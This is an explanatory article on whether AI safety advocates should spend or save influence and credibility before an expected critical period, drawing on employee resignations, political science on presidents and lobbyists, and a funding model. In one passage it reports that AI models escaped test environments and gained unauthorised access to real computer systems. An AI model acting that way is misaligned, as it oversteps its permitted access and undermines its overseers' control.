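# Saving or spending influence and credibility before a critical period in AI

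## What it means to save or spend influence over AI

People who want artificial intelligence (AI) to be developed safely often have some influence over the organisations that build or regulate it. They may know a minister's adviser, have a reputation for sound judgement, or work at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Using that influence now can leave less of it for later, when many of them expect the most important decisions to be made. Whether to save or spend it is therefore a question of timing. Researchers on catastrophic risk were discussing a general version of this problem by 2014.

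A safety researcher at such a company might believe that next month's model release is unsafe. She can object in public, or she can stay quiet to preserve her influence over a later release that she expects to be more dangerous. Objecting now might delay the release, but it might also make the people who will decide on the later one trust her less. Staying quiet preserves her influence only if she still works there when the later release comes and anyone still listens to her.

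Employees at AI companies face this choice. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, summarised a November report by the news site Axios that staff at both companies fear internal systems are becoming too powerful ever to release safely. Axios drew on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Two months earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Two of his colleagues then backed him in public while keeping their jobs (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted a similar warning in a personal capacity. Some employees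 can therefore warn the public without resigning, but two team leaders at one company are a poor guide to what a junior researcher elsewhere could say without penalty.

### Relationships, credibility and positions

Relationships grow slowly, as someone proves useful, keeps confidences and continues to show up. People use them by asking for things. They weaken when the contact changes jobs, when requests come too often, or when one side embarrasses the other. Relationships and a person's general standing together make up political capital, which is the goodwill, favours, access and standing that let someone get others to act on a contested matter.

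Researchers who speak out may also spend goodwill that their colleagues rely on. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau urged safety researchers to publicly support a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). A Google DeepMind researcher replied that he did not much fear being fired for this, but he did fear that senior figures would come to see safety researchers as a whole as "radical troublemakers". That would make it harder for colleagues who were quietly trying to persuade particular decision-makers.

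Credibility is how far others believe someone's claims before they can check them. People build it by making claims that prove right and by being candid when it is to their disadvantage. Listeners rely on it when they act on a claim without verifying it, but this doesn't necessarily reduce it. False alarms damage credibility, as does the discovery that someone knew of a danger and kept quiet. Another participant in the same discussion thought that lab staff underrate how much credibility they would gain by speaking plainly if the world later came to accept the danger.

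A position is a job, board seat or official post that carries a say in decisions. An employer or a government grants it and can take it back. Ordinary use does not deplete it, so a safety lead who has reviewed ten releases can review an eleventh. Its main advantage is proximity to the people who make decisions. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* explains that inside a company, some manager has the job of persuading the relevant people that a piece of safety work matters, and this more direct route to them matters more if advanced AI is close. Positions also change the people in them, who may end up serving the institution they meant to influence, a process called capture.

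People who hold a position also don't decide how long they keep it. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, called the reasons that the three say they received "really weak", and OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust without saying what it was. Whoever is right, someone who plans to hold a position for five years has to allow for losing it in the second year.

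### What spending uses up

Spending influence means using it for a result now in a way that may leave less of it for later. Whether it shrinks, and by how much, depends on the kind of influence. A favour is the simplest case. An adviser who gets a clause into a draft bill because a friend asked will be slower to help again until the friend has done something in return.

A public warning is more like betting credibility than spending it. Suppose the researcher warns that the new model will break into other companies' systems. If it does, more people will believe her next warning. If the model does no harm, she loses credibility, and if nobody can tell either way, she has risked her credibility without gaining any.

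Researchers who resign give up their position, and what they gain in return varies enormously. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. But several researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings, so resigning alone cannot explain the response. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, attribute the surge of attention partly to the heads of frontier companies calling for a slowdown in the same days. Such attention also does not necessarily change any decisions.

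Some ways of pressing a point use up less influence. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026) recommends that staff consider threatening to quit unless they get what they want, preferably as a group, because a company can replace one researcher far more easily than a dozen. If the threat works, the researchers keep their jobs, but if the company ignores it, they end up either unemployed or less believable. Wording also matters. Bagiński and Buteau allow that a researcher could back a ban and still keep her political capital by not calling the present state of AI research insane.

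Holding influence means leaving it unused, or building more, in order to use it later. A researcher who spends three years earning the trust of the people who approve releases will have more influence at the end, but one who has only avoided trouble may have less, because her allies have moved on. If the companies' own scientists hold their influence by staying silent and carrying on as usual, politicians who look to them for signs of alarm may conclude that the scientists have matters under control.

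### Reasons to act now and reasons to wait

The case for using influence now is that influence decays when nobody uses it and that time is short. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* gives an example of how quickly the political mood can change. In November 2023 the British government held an "AI Safety Summit". By early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Anyone who had saved up goodwill with ministers in 2023 would have found it harder to use in 2025.

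Employees may also have limited time to use their influence. Their bargaining power comes from being scarce, and companies will need them less if AI systems take over AI research. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* warns that this could begin within a year. Wiblin adds that events now often move faster than legislation, so pressure from staff and the public is the faster check.

The case for holding influence rests on later decisions mattering more than today's. Suppose a decision three years away matters ten times as much. Influence that loses half its strength by then would still achieve five times as much as it would today. With only an even chance of being able to use it, the expected gain would be two and a half times as large. These figures are invented, but holding is better whenever the ratio of later stakes to today's, multiplied by the share of influence that survives and by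 the chance of being able to use it, exceeds one. An Anthropic employee in the discussion of Bagiński and Buteau's post reasoned along these lines. He thought a global moratorium would improve on the status quo, but he did little advocacy for one in 2025 and wanted to prepare for a push after "warning shots", incidents alarming enough to shift public opinion.

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the writer Scott Alexander as supporting a global pause but doubting that it will happen. On this account, a good outcome without a pause depends on companies still having people inside who take the danger seriously, and a campaign for those people to quit removes them. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks that resigning and publicly raising the alarm plainly works, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason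 to continue. Part of this dispute is not about timing, because if the work itself is wrong, no amount of later influence would justify it.

Another weakness of waiting is that it is convenient for the person who waits. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He described how he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. A researcher who is saving her objection for a worse release can give the same reason before every release, unless she has decided beforehand what would be bad enough to object to.

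A different answer is to use influence in ways that increase it. A warning that proves right does this, and so does a proposal useful enough that officials ask for another. Whittlestone recommends simultaneously pursuing what governments will accept today, drafting stronger measures for when concern rises, and making the public case that would bring that time closer. She concedes that any one person or organisation would be unlikely to succeed at this, and counts on several to coordinate. The advice removes much of the conflict between now and later for a field as a whole, but it helps the researcher less because she has only one seat and cannot divide it among these efforts.

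### Why anyone expects a critical period

To save influence over AI is to hold it for a critical period, the time in which decisions about very capable AI have their largest and least reversible effects. The reasoning is that a mistake with a weak system does limited damage and its makers can withdraw it, whereas a mistake with a system that can act on its own, or build its successor, may leave nobody able to correct it. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, wrote in Time that actions "over the next two to 10 years will determine the outcome". Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI company's culture is broken* quotes him and also notes critics' complaint that nobody can verify or falsify such warnings.

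Events in 2026 partly supported the expectation. Huamani reports that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow the automated development of AI. According to Nolan, OpenAI nonetheless began training a new model on August 28, which it describes as significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable model it had released.

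This is good evidence that the pace is fast and that company decisions already affect outsiders, but weaker evidence that the decisive choices will cluster in a future period. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that "crunch-time is now". If so, people who are still saving their influence have begun to miss it. If important decisions instead keep arriving at a steady rate, there is no critical period to save for. Whether one lies ahead also depends on when far more capable systems will arrive, and forecasts of that vary widely.

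Speed also affects whether a position is useful once the critical period begins. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left in the autumn of 2026. He said that he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that the pace inside made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. Yet people inside could still stop a release at least once. At about the same time, OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, Formosa Deportiva reports.

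### Origins in work on the timing of effort

The problem grew out of the broader question of when to do work that reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done. One reason to delay is that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone who spends a decade on a distant threat may find that she worked on the wrong part of it, or that others would have done the work anyway.

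Several other considerations favour an early start. Course setting, or correcting a field's direction, is more valuable before the field has gone far the wrong way. Self-improvement brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner, and Ord lists "gaining political or other influence" under this heading, next to education. Growth compounds, and Ord thought an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some projects also have stages that must be done in order, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

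Ord concluded that people should build general-purpose resources first and do direct work on particular risks later. He counted political influence among these resources because people who have it can use it for whatever proves most important. He found it plausible that specific research done at once had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much value if done early. These guesses assumed that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years off, which he inferred from a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. By his argument, people should shift effort from building resources to using them as that interval shrinks.

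Twelve years later, the Effective Altruism Forum brought back its copy of the Global Priorities Project essay and asked readers whether the field should have put more into funding, power and community. One reader replied that the field still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. A handful of comments can't settle the question, but it was fair to ask after the field had a decade to follow the essay's advice.

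Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, answered Ord with a reason to do more direct work early. If AI arrives late, many people will have had time to prepare for it. If it arrives soon, only those already working can help, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort. He compared a soon scenario S, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a later scenario L, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years out. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources x that go into it, so one more unit adds an amount proportional to 1/x. The relative value v of extra work is then

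v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and r is the total of resources that the problem will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected between five and eight estimates of each ratio from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work on the soon scenario came out about three times as valuable, even though the typical estimate made that scenario much the less likely.

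His second model lets work attract more work. If effort on each problem grows exponentially, a one percent boost today is still a one percent boost at the deadline, whenever that falls. On a logarithmic scale its benefit is then the same for both problems, and what matters is how cheaply someone can produce it, which depends on the work h already done:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

With a median of 3 for the last ratio, this gives 0.66, which favours the later scenario by about 1.5 to 1. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and warned that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's could reverse the result. The result depends heavily on the probabilities. With the other medians fixed, both models favour the soon scenario once p(S)/p(L) passes one third, which means a chance of more than one in four that AI comes within the 20 years, given that it comes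 within the 70.

Both authors were writing about labour, and their reasoning applies only partly to influence. Cotton-Barratt did see a risk to credibility. If work on early scenarios grew too large and conveyed too much confidence, its advocates would look silly when AI failed to arrive on schedule, and would then find it harder to get attention for the more likely scenario, in which AI arrives later. He thought people could guard against this. Ord's advice on self-improvement covers only gains that last and need little upkeep. Unlike a degree, a minister's goodwill may not meet that condition, and neither author estimated how fast it fades.

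## Whether political capital can be stored

Ord's advice to build general-purpose resources early applies only to resources that last. The phrase "political capital" implies that influence lasts, like a bank balance that grows with every favour someone does, stays the same until she needs it and shrinks with every request. Political scientists have tested parts of this picture, mostly on American presidents, whose successes in Congress they can count, and on Washington lobbyists, whose firms must disclose what clients pay them.

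### Presidents lose influence as they gain skill

Richard Neustadt's book *Presidential Power* (1960) shaped much of the later work on the subject. Rutledge (2009), in *Agenda-Setting and Presidential Power in the United States*, credits Neustadt with the idea that a president has personal power beyond the formal powers of the office. According to Neustadt, one source of this power is professional reputation, meaning how skilled members of Congress, officials and others in Washington expect the president to be, and how determined they expect him to be to use that skill. A president cannot store this reputation for later, because these people revise their expectations as they watch him, even when he does nothing.

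*The President's Agenda* (Light, 1982) measured presidents' loss of influence using the proposals they sent to Congress between 1960 and 1980. Pfiffner (1988), in *The President's Legislative Agenda*, reports Light's main finding that Congress eventually passed 72 percent of the items introduced between January and March of a president's first year, 39 percent of those from April to June, and 25 percent of those from July to September. Light concluded that presidents start with the most political capital they will ever have and must use it before it disappears. Their popularity is usually highest at the start, and hard decisions then make Congress less sympathetic. After the first year, members turn to the midterm elections, in which the president's party nearly always loses seats. Lyndon Johnson gave a similar reason for pushing his programme so hard: "Every day I lose a little more political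 capital."

Light's numbers are good evidence that early proposals do better, but they don't yield a yearly rate of decay. A fall from 72 to 25 percent in six months would imply that political capital has a half-life of about four months, which is too fast to believe, and the early and late proposals were different. A new president has reason to begin with whatever is popular and already drafted, so the bills he introduces in August may be harder to pass at any time. Presidents' caution creates a bias in the other direction. Cohen, in *The President's Legislative Policy Agenda, 1789–2002*, argues that presidents often anticipate how Congress will react and adjust their agendas. A weakened president who asks only for what he can get will have a success rate that overstates his influence.

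The decline isn't always steady either. When Bill Clinton was asked in late 1997, his fifth year in office, whether he was already a lame duck, he listed what had passed that year, including a balanced-budget law and a treaty banning chemical weapons.

Light also found that presidents become more competent while their influence falls. Jimmy Carter's first months show what can happen when influence is high and competence is low. In early 1977 he decided to cut some water projects from the budget because their benefits did not justify their costs. Members of Congress valued these projects as a service to their districts, and Carter had not consulted some of those members. Bert Lance, his budget director, later described the result as "100 percent alienation". The Senate restored the projects by attaching them to an economic stimulus bill that Carter wanted. According to Pfiffner, stories of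 other early slights, such as unreturned phone calls, continued to hurt Carter long after his staff had fixed the problem.

When to act then depends on which of the two changes faster. If the result of acting is influence multiplied by competence, waiting a year pays only when

(1 + c)(1 − d) > 1

where c is the proportion by which competence grows over the year and d is the proportion of influence lost. An official who loses 20 percent of her influence in a year has to become more than 25 percent more effective to come out ahead. An AI researcher who has just entered government may well improve by that much in her first year, while an experienced official probably won't. The formula leaves out the harm that a clumsy first attempt does to later influence, so it understates the case for newcomers to begin with something small.

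But skill does not guarantee results. Light later observed in *Domestic Policy Making* that over forty years presidents' domestic proposals became fewer and less novel even as the White House added staff to develop them, though he allowed that the two trends might be unrelated. The political scientist George Edwards studied several decades of congressional votes and found no systematic relationship between presidents' legislative skills and the support Congress gave them. Skilled presidents did not win more even of the close votes, where skill should matter most. Edwards thought ideology, constituents and the number of seats each party held had much more effect.

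Pfiffner replies that voting records miss some of what presidents achieve, and that a lack of skill can still do damage. Carter's head of congressional liaison believed that members sometimes voted against a president "just out of damn spite". But if Edwards is mostly right, much of what looks like a president's capital is the size of his party in Congress, which he cannot save for later.

### What happened to Bush's capital

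Two days after winning re-election in November 2004, George W. Bush told reporters that he had earned political capital in the campaign and intended to spend it. He spent much of it on a plan to change Social Security, the public pension scheme, by letting workers put part of their payroll taxes into personal investment accounts. He toured the country in 2005 to promote the plan, but neither house of Congress voted on it, even though his party controlled both.

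Bush may have overestimated how much political capital he had. Pfiffner lists circumstances that help a president with Congress, including a landslide, a larger share of the vote in members' districts than the members won, and lasting popularity. Bush had won about 51 percent of the national vote. A representative who had won her seat comfortably owed him little, and pensioners would be voting in her next election.

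The White House Transition Project's *Potential of Presidential Leadership* (2020) offers a more radical explanation. It argues that a president's power to change policy depends on correctly judging the opportunities he already has, and rarely if ever on persuading people. Presidents who try to create opportunities tend to fail, and they hurt themselves when they don't see how limited their influence is. On this reading, Bush had no general influence from winning an election that he could use to change pensions. The attacks of September 2001 had earlier revived his presidency, but mainly on matters of war.

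One failure isn't enough to show which of these explanations is right, since an unpopular plan might have failed even under a president with plenty of goodwill. But it is still a reason not to assume that influence transfers from one subject to another. A government may trust an adviser completely on export controls for computer chips but refuse to listen to her on whether a company should release an AI model.

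### When the contact leaves

Lobbyists allow a cleaner test because their revenue reflects the value of their connections, and a connection can end on a date the lobbyist did not choose. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied congressional staff who became lobbyists. When a senator left office, the lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24 percent of their revenue.

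Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the politician the lobbyist had worked for left office. They then compared that change with the change for lobbyists whose former employers, in the same party and chamber, had stayed. A lobbyist does not become less able on the day a senator retires, so this method separates the effect of the connection from that of talent, which a simple comparison between well-connected lobbyists and others would not do. Their May 2011 draft describes half-yearly data from 1998 to 2008, in which departures affected 233 lobbyists, 88 of them through the Senate. The median loss was about $182,000 a year, counting the full value of every contract on which the lobbyist worked.

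Lobbyists' revenue had no clear trend in the three years before a senator's exit, fell sharply in the six months afterwards and was still 20 percent lower three years later. The loss depended on the politician's power. It was 36 percent for senators on the Finance Committee, 31 percent for those on Appropriations and 35 percent for members of Ways and Means, the House tax-writing committee. Exits by politicians on none of the main money committees had no detectable effect. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an earlier draft in which the drop also appeared in a small sample of unexpected exits. This makes it less likely that the senator's career was already declining and reducing the lobbyist's revenue before the exit.

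The 24 percent measures how much of a lobbyist's business depended on one person. It is not a rate of decay, because the connection to that person may have lost nearly all its value. Someone whose only influence over AI policy is a friendship with a minister's adviser could lose far more than a quarter of that influence when the adviser leaves.

Lobbyists' revenue stayed flat before the exit, which fits poorly with the idea of influence as a bank balance. Lobbyists use their connections constantly, so repeated requests should have run the balance down, and those who saw a retirement coming should have hurried to use what was left. About half of the exits were voluntary retirements, and some lobbyists presumably had notice. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues suggest that most exits may have come as a surprise, or that lobbyists could not or would not extract more while the connection lasted. This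 kind of influence is more like a wage than savings, because it brings in income for as long as the contact keeps the job, and the lobbyist cannot collect future income early. The comparison with AI is limited, because lobbyists may keep their requests modest or return favors with help at election time, whereas asking an official to oppose a powerful company over an AI release is a much larger request.

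A tie to one person therefore tends to end in a single step, on someone else's schedule. If the contact leaves with probability h in any year, the chance that the tie still works after t years is

(1 − h)^t

If each contact has a 20 percent chance of leaving each year, about half of such ties survive for three years. A half-life of 2.8 years, the figure used for influence in one funding model, corresponds to a yearly loss of about 22 percent. These averages describe a large collection of ties reasonably well but a single tie badly, because a single tie either works or doesn't. Several contacts also give less protection than their number suggests if they all belong to one government, since one election can remove them all.

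Conversely, lobbying firms gain revenue when an employee leaves for a government job. Using records from 2001 to 2020, Egerod and McCrain found that these firms' revenue rose by 36 percent, or roughly $320,000 a year, and that connections to congressional offices were worth more than connections to executive agencies. Clients evidently pay for access to people who are in office now, but higher revenue does not prove that they got the policies they wanted. Bombardini and Trebbi's review of this literature, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, lists the effect of lobbying on policy among the main unresolved problems.

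### Contacts compared with expertise

Expertise belongs to the person who has it, so it should last even after that person's contacts leave. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* summarises an older view among researchers that clients hire former staff for what they know. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) compared connections and expertise using American lobbying records from 1999 to 2008, which named about 37,000 lobbyists. They treated a lobbyist's campaign donations to a politician as a sign of a connection. They counted a lobbyist as a specialist if at least a quarter of her work, by dollar value, concerned the same issue in every year she was active.

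When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to that politician became more likely to work on defence. This supports the view that lobbyists' contacts determine which subjects they work on, since a lobbyist who had chosen her contacts for their work on health would have had more reason to stay with health.

Clients also paid more for contacts. A lobbying report that named someone with a relevant connection was worth 8 to 10 percent more than a similar report without one, while a relevant specialist added 3 to 5 percent. Bertrand and colleagues then estimated what individual lobbyists added, using those who had been active for at least six years and had worked in changing teams. Specialists earned no premium in that analysis, while lobbyists with five or more connections earned 6 to 10 percent more.

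These premiums are correlations. The comparison controlled for issue, year and team size, but richer or more determined clients may still hire better-connected lobbyists. Prices also reflect scarcity, and expertise can be cheap because clients can get it elsewhere, such as from an academic. Politicians do appear to want expertise. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, about 17 percent of non-specialists belonged to the opposite party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. A specialist is therefore somewhat more likely to still get a hearing when the other party takes over.

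When spending on an issue rose, specialists in it did not earn more on average, because non-specialists moved in. Someone who has studied AI policy for ten years, hoping her knowledge will become valuable once AI dominates politics, may likewise find that many others have moved into the field by then.

The value of contacts also rises and falls with elections. Republican lobbyists earned up to 30 percent more than Democratic ones in 2005, the first year of Bush's second term. Access to the governing party was near its highest price, yet Bush could not get Congress to vote on his main domestic proposal, a Social Security plan. This is a good reason to doubt that the price of access measures power over policy. Elections also affect hiring. LegiStorm's *Revolving door in Congress* counted 125 lobbyists who moved into jobs in Congress in 2025, when Republicans took control of both houses and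 the presidency, against 77 the year before. Of the 125, 91 were Republicans. LegiStorm notes that fewer lobbyists usually move in a presidential election year such as 2024, which explains part of the rise.

A wide network of colleagues depends less on any one politician. In *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain counted everyone who had ever shared a congressional office with a lobbyist and still worked in Congress during that person's first year as a lobbyist. Having 128 such ties rather than 70 predicted about $155,000 more revenue in that year, or roughly $2,700 for each extra tie. The published version, *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), concludes that these ties are the main reason former staff are more valuable as lobbyists.

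McCrain's analysis adjusts for job title and for the chamber in which the lobbyist had worked. But because no sudden event cuts the ties, it cannot separate the value of the ties from the value of whatever made someone well connected in the first place, such as sociability or a job in a busy office. It does suggest that relationships can be made to last longer by having many of them with junior colleagues. A network of a hundred such colleagues shrinks gradually, and some of them will rise to senior posts.

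### Whether using influence builds it

A rival view holds that influence grows with successful use and shrinks without it. When someone wins, others expect her to win again, so they join her instead of resisting. Someone who never asks for anything gives others no reason to think about what she wants. On this view people earn credit by getting their way, unlike in the psychologist Edwin Hollander's idea that they earn it by conforming to the group. Pfiffner accepts part of the rival view, since he advises presidents to seek early victories that set the tone for the rest of the term.

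The record of the most successful presidents is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that wins accumulate. Franklin Roosevelt, Johnson and Ronald Reagan had great success with Congress early in their presidencies, but none of them sustained it. Reagan's support score, a yearly measure of how often Congress sided with him, fell from 80 percent in his first year to below 50 percent in 1987. If victories built capital that carried over, these three should have grown stronger. But they had already passed the proposals that were easiest to pass, and by 1987 Reagan faced an opposition that controlled both houses. Their wins might have helped, but not enough to offset these disadvantages.

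Supporters of the rival view can point out that popular presidents do better in Congress, but the popularity may come first. In *The State of the Modern Presidency*, Eizenstat, who had been Carter's domestic policy adviser, considers a strong economy the most important factor in keeping a president popular enough to govern. A boom could therefore raise both a president's approval and his success with Congress, so that his victories would seem to have made him popular even if they hadn't. Eizenstat also thought that a president should concentrate on a few big items, which makes most sense if attention and goodwill run out with use.

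Congressional staff provide better evidence for the rival view. *Exit Strategy* found that members of Congress who employed future lobbyists produced more legislation, especially in those employees' last terms on staff. The proposed explanation is that staff who hope to become lobbyists are showing potential employers what they can do. If so, they build their reputations by using their influence, and holding back would hurt their job prospects. The pattern is only an association, and able people may both pass more bills and attract more job offers. But it fits Neustadt's account, in which a person's influence depends on how skilled others expect them to be.

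There is almost no direct evidence for the other half of the rival view, that idle influence wastes away. Lobbying data can't provide it, because inactive lobbyists don't file reports. Johnson lost capital daily while using it as hard as he could, so his experience doesn't show what would have happened if he had waited.

The two views also concern different uses of influence. If a safety researcher persuades her company to add one more test before a release, and the test finds a real fault, she has probably gained influence by showing that she is worth listening to. If she forces a six-month delay over the objections of everyone who wanted the release, she may have fewer allies the next time, even though she won. Neither the presidential nor the lobbying studies measure this difference directly, but it explains why small successes can build influence while a long run of hard-fought victories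 uses it up.

### Which assets last

If the most valuable contacts also lose their value soonest, it is better to exchange them for something lasting than to save them. Reagan did this with his first-year popularity. His support in Congress faded, but the budget laws he had won set the terms of his fiscal disputes with Congress for the next six years. Similarly, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which Congress passed in 1995, still required firms to report their revenue 25 years later, long after many of the members who voted for it had left.

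An adviser who has a minister's trust for perhaps two years could use it to get a reporting duty for AI companies into law, or to have the ministry create a permanent technical team. Either measure might still work after the adviser and the minister have left. This is worth doing only if the measure is good enough, because mistakes in a durable law last too. Once the adviser has used up the minister's trust, it also won't be available in an emergency that no law anticipated.

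Researchers have measured the loss directly only for ties to one person, so the order of the other assets rests partly on inference.

| Asset, most durable first | Evidence for its place | What is only inference |
|---|---|---|
| Written law | Reagan's first-year budget laws outlasted his influence over Congress, as Pfiffner describes. The 1995 disclosure law still produced the records that Egerod and McCrain used. | Two surviving laws don't show how often later governments repeal or neglect others. Executive orders are easier to reverse. |
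| Expertise | It does not depend on any one contact, and Bertrand and colleagues found that specialists had more connections across party lines. | Nobody in these studies measured how quickly knowledge goes out of date. In AI it may do so within a year or two. |
| Reputation | Carter's early mistakes hurt him long after his staff had corrected them, according to Pfiffner. | The case concerns a bad reputation. A good one may be easier to lose. |
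| Tie to an office | Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found larger losses when the departing politician sat on a powerful committee, so part of a connection's value comes from the office. | No study here tested whether a working relationship with an office survives a new occupant. |
| Tie to one person | Lobbyists lost 24 percent of their revenue when their senator left and were still 20 percent down three years later, as Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found. | The figures describe former Senate staff. Ties to ministers or to executives of AI companies may end sooner or matter more. |

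## How timelines change how much to spend now

The faster influence decays, the more it matters how long someone has to keep it. A relationship with a minister's adviser may well last until a critical period two years away, but almost certainly not until one fifteen years away. Whether to save or use influence therefore depends on timelines, which are beliefs about when AI of a given capability will arrive. Most of the mathematical work on this question is about money. Charitable funders who want to make AI safer have to decide how much of their capital to spend each year, and some of that money buys influence.

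### A funder who buys research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder that controls all the money set aside for AI safety. The funder wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. Each year it chooses how much to spend on research and how much on influence, and the rest earns interest. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the funder's degree of control over AGI development, whether through personal connections or laws.

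The funder's money M grows at an interest rate r and falls with spending on research, x_R, and on influence, x_I:

dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

Spending increases the stocks of research R and influence I, and both decay. With Cook and Corlouer's preferred inputs, the equations are

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The exponent of 0.2 in the second equation means that returns to spending on influence diminish steeply. A funder that doubles its spending in a year gains only 15 percent more new influence, and it would have to spend 32 times as much to gain twice as much. The exponent of 0.3 means that existing influence makes new influence cheaper, because a good reputation helps to win people over. If a funder has twice as much existing influence, the same spending produces 23 percent more new influence. Cook and Corlouer also considered that existing influence could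 make new influence harder to gain, because a funder runs out of easy opportunities or arouses suspicion by amassing power, but they thought this effect was weaker.

The final term is decay. Influence decays at 0.25 a year, which gives it a half-life of 2.8 years, and research decays at 0.03 a year, which gives it a half-life of about 23 years. One reason influence fades so fast is that the AI companies a funder has influence over may fall behind others. The factor c stands for competition from others who want to influence AI. Cook and Corlouer set it at 1 in 2015, 0.9 in 2017 and 0.6 in 2022, so a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015. They expected c to fall eventually to 0.02, which would make influence fifty times as expensive as in 2015.

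Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ determines how easily research can make up for a lack of influence or the reverse. The chance Q that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given moment is a logistic function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve with its steepest point at S₀, and l determines how steep it is. Extra preparedness helps little when the funder is far from ready or already safe, and helps most in between. The funder then maximises Q weighted by p(t), the probability that AGI arrives at time t:

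U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−0.02t) dt

The factor e^(−0.02t) discounts later successes by about 2 percent a year, because another catastrophe might make the work useless before then. No formula gives the best spending schedule, so a computer searches for it and may not find it.

### How fast the funder should spend

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median dates of AGI and three levels of difficulty. The table gives the approximate share of capital the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

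| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders were spending between 1 and 3 percent a year on AI risk. Compared with constant spending of 4 percent a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39 percent in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 percent in the hard case with a 2050 median. About half of the spending went to influence in every scenario, although spending on influence fell faster in later decades as competition made it more expensive.

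Difficulty has opposite effects in the first column and the other two, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder that is far from ready but has decades left can save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is probably eight years away, the funder doesn't have time to wait. When Cook and Corlouer varied the budget, they similarly found that a funder with ten times the money should spend at a much higher rate, while one with a tenth of it should save.

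These percentages are less precise than they look. The model has about 40 inputs that a user can change, and Cook, who chose the values, wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". His 90 percent range for the decay of influence ran from 0.15 to 3 a year, which means a half-life between four and a half years and less than three months. More than half of the wealth he used to derive the starting budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month.

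Later that November, Cook added a simulation that varied nearly all the inputs at random and allowed the funder's capital to fall. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. The simulation used few samples, but it supported the claim that funders were spending too slowly. Rates near 35 percent make sense only for someone confident that AGI is close.

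A funder that expects AGI soon might still do better to save for a late arrival if nothing done in the next few years could help. In the model, this was rarely the best strategy. It was best when success was very unlikely at first but a few decades of work could reach the point where further work raised the odds quickly, when the discount rate was low, and when influence either mattered little or did not become much more expensive.

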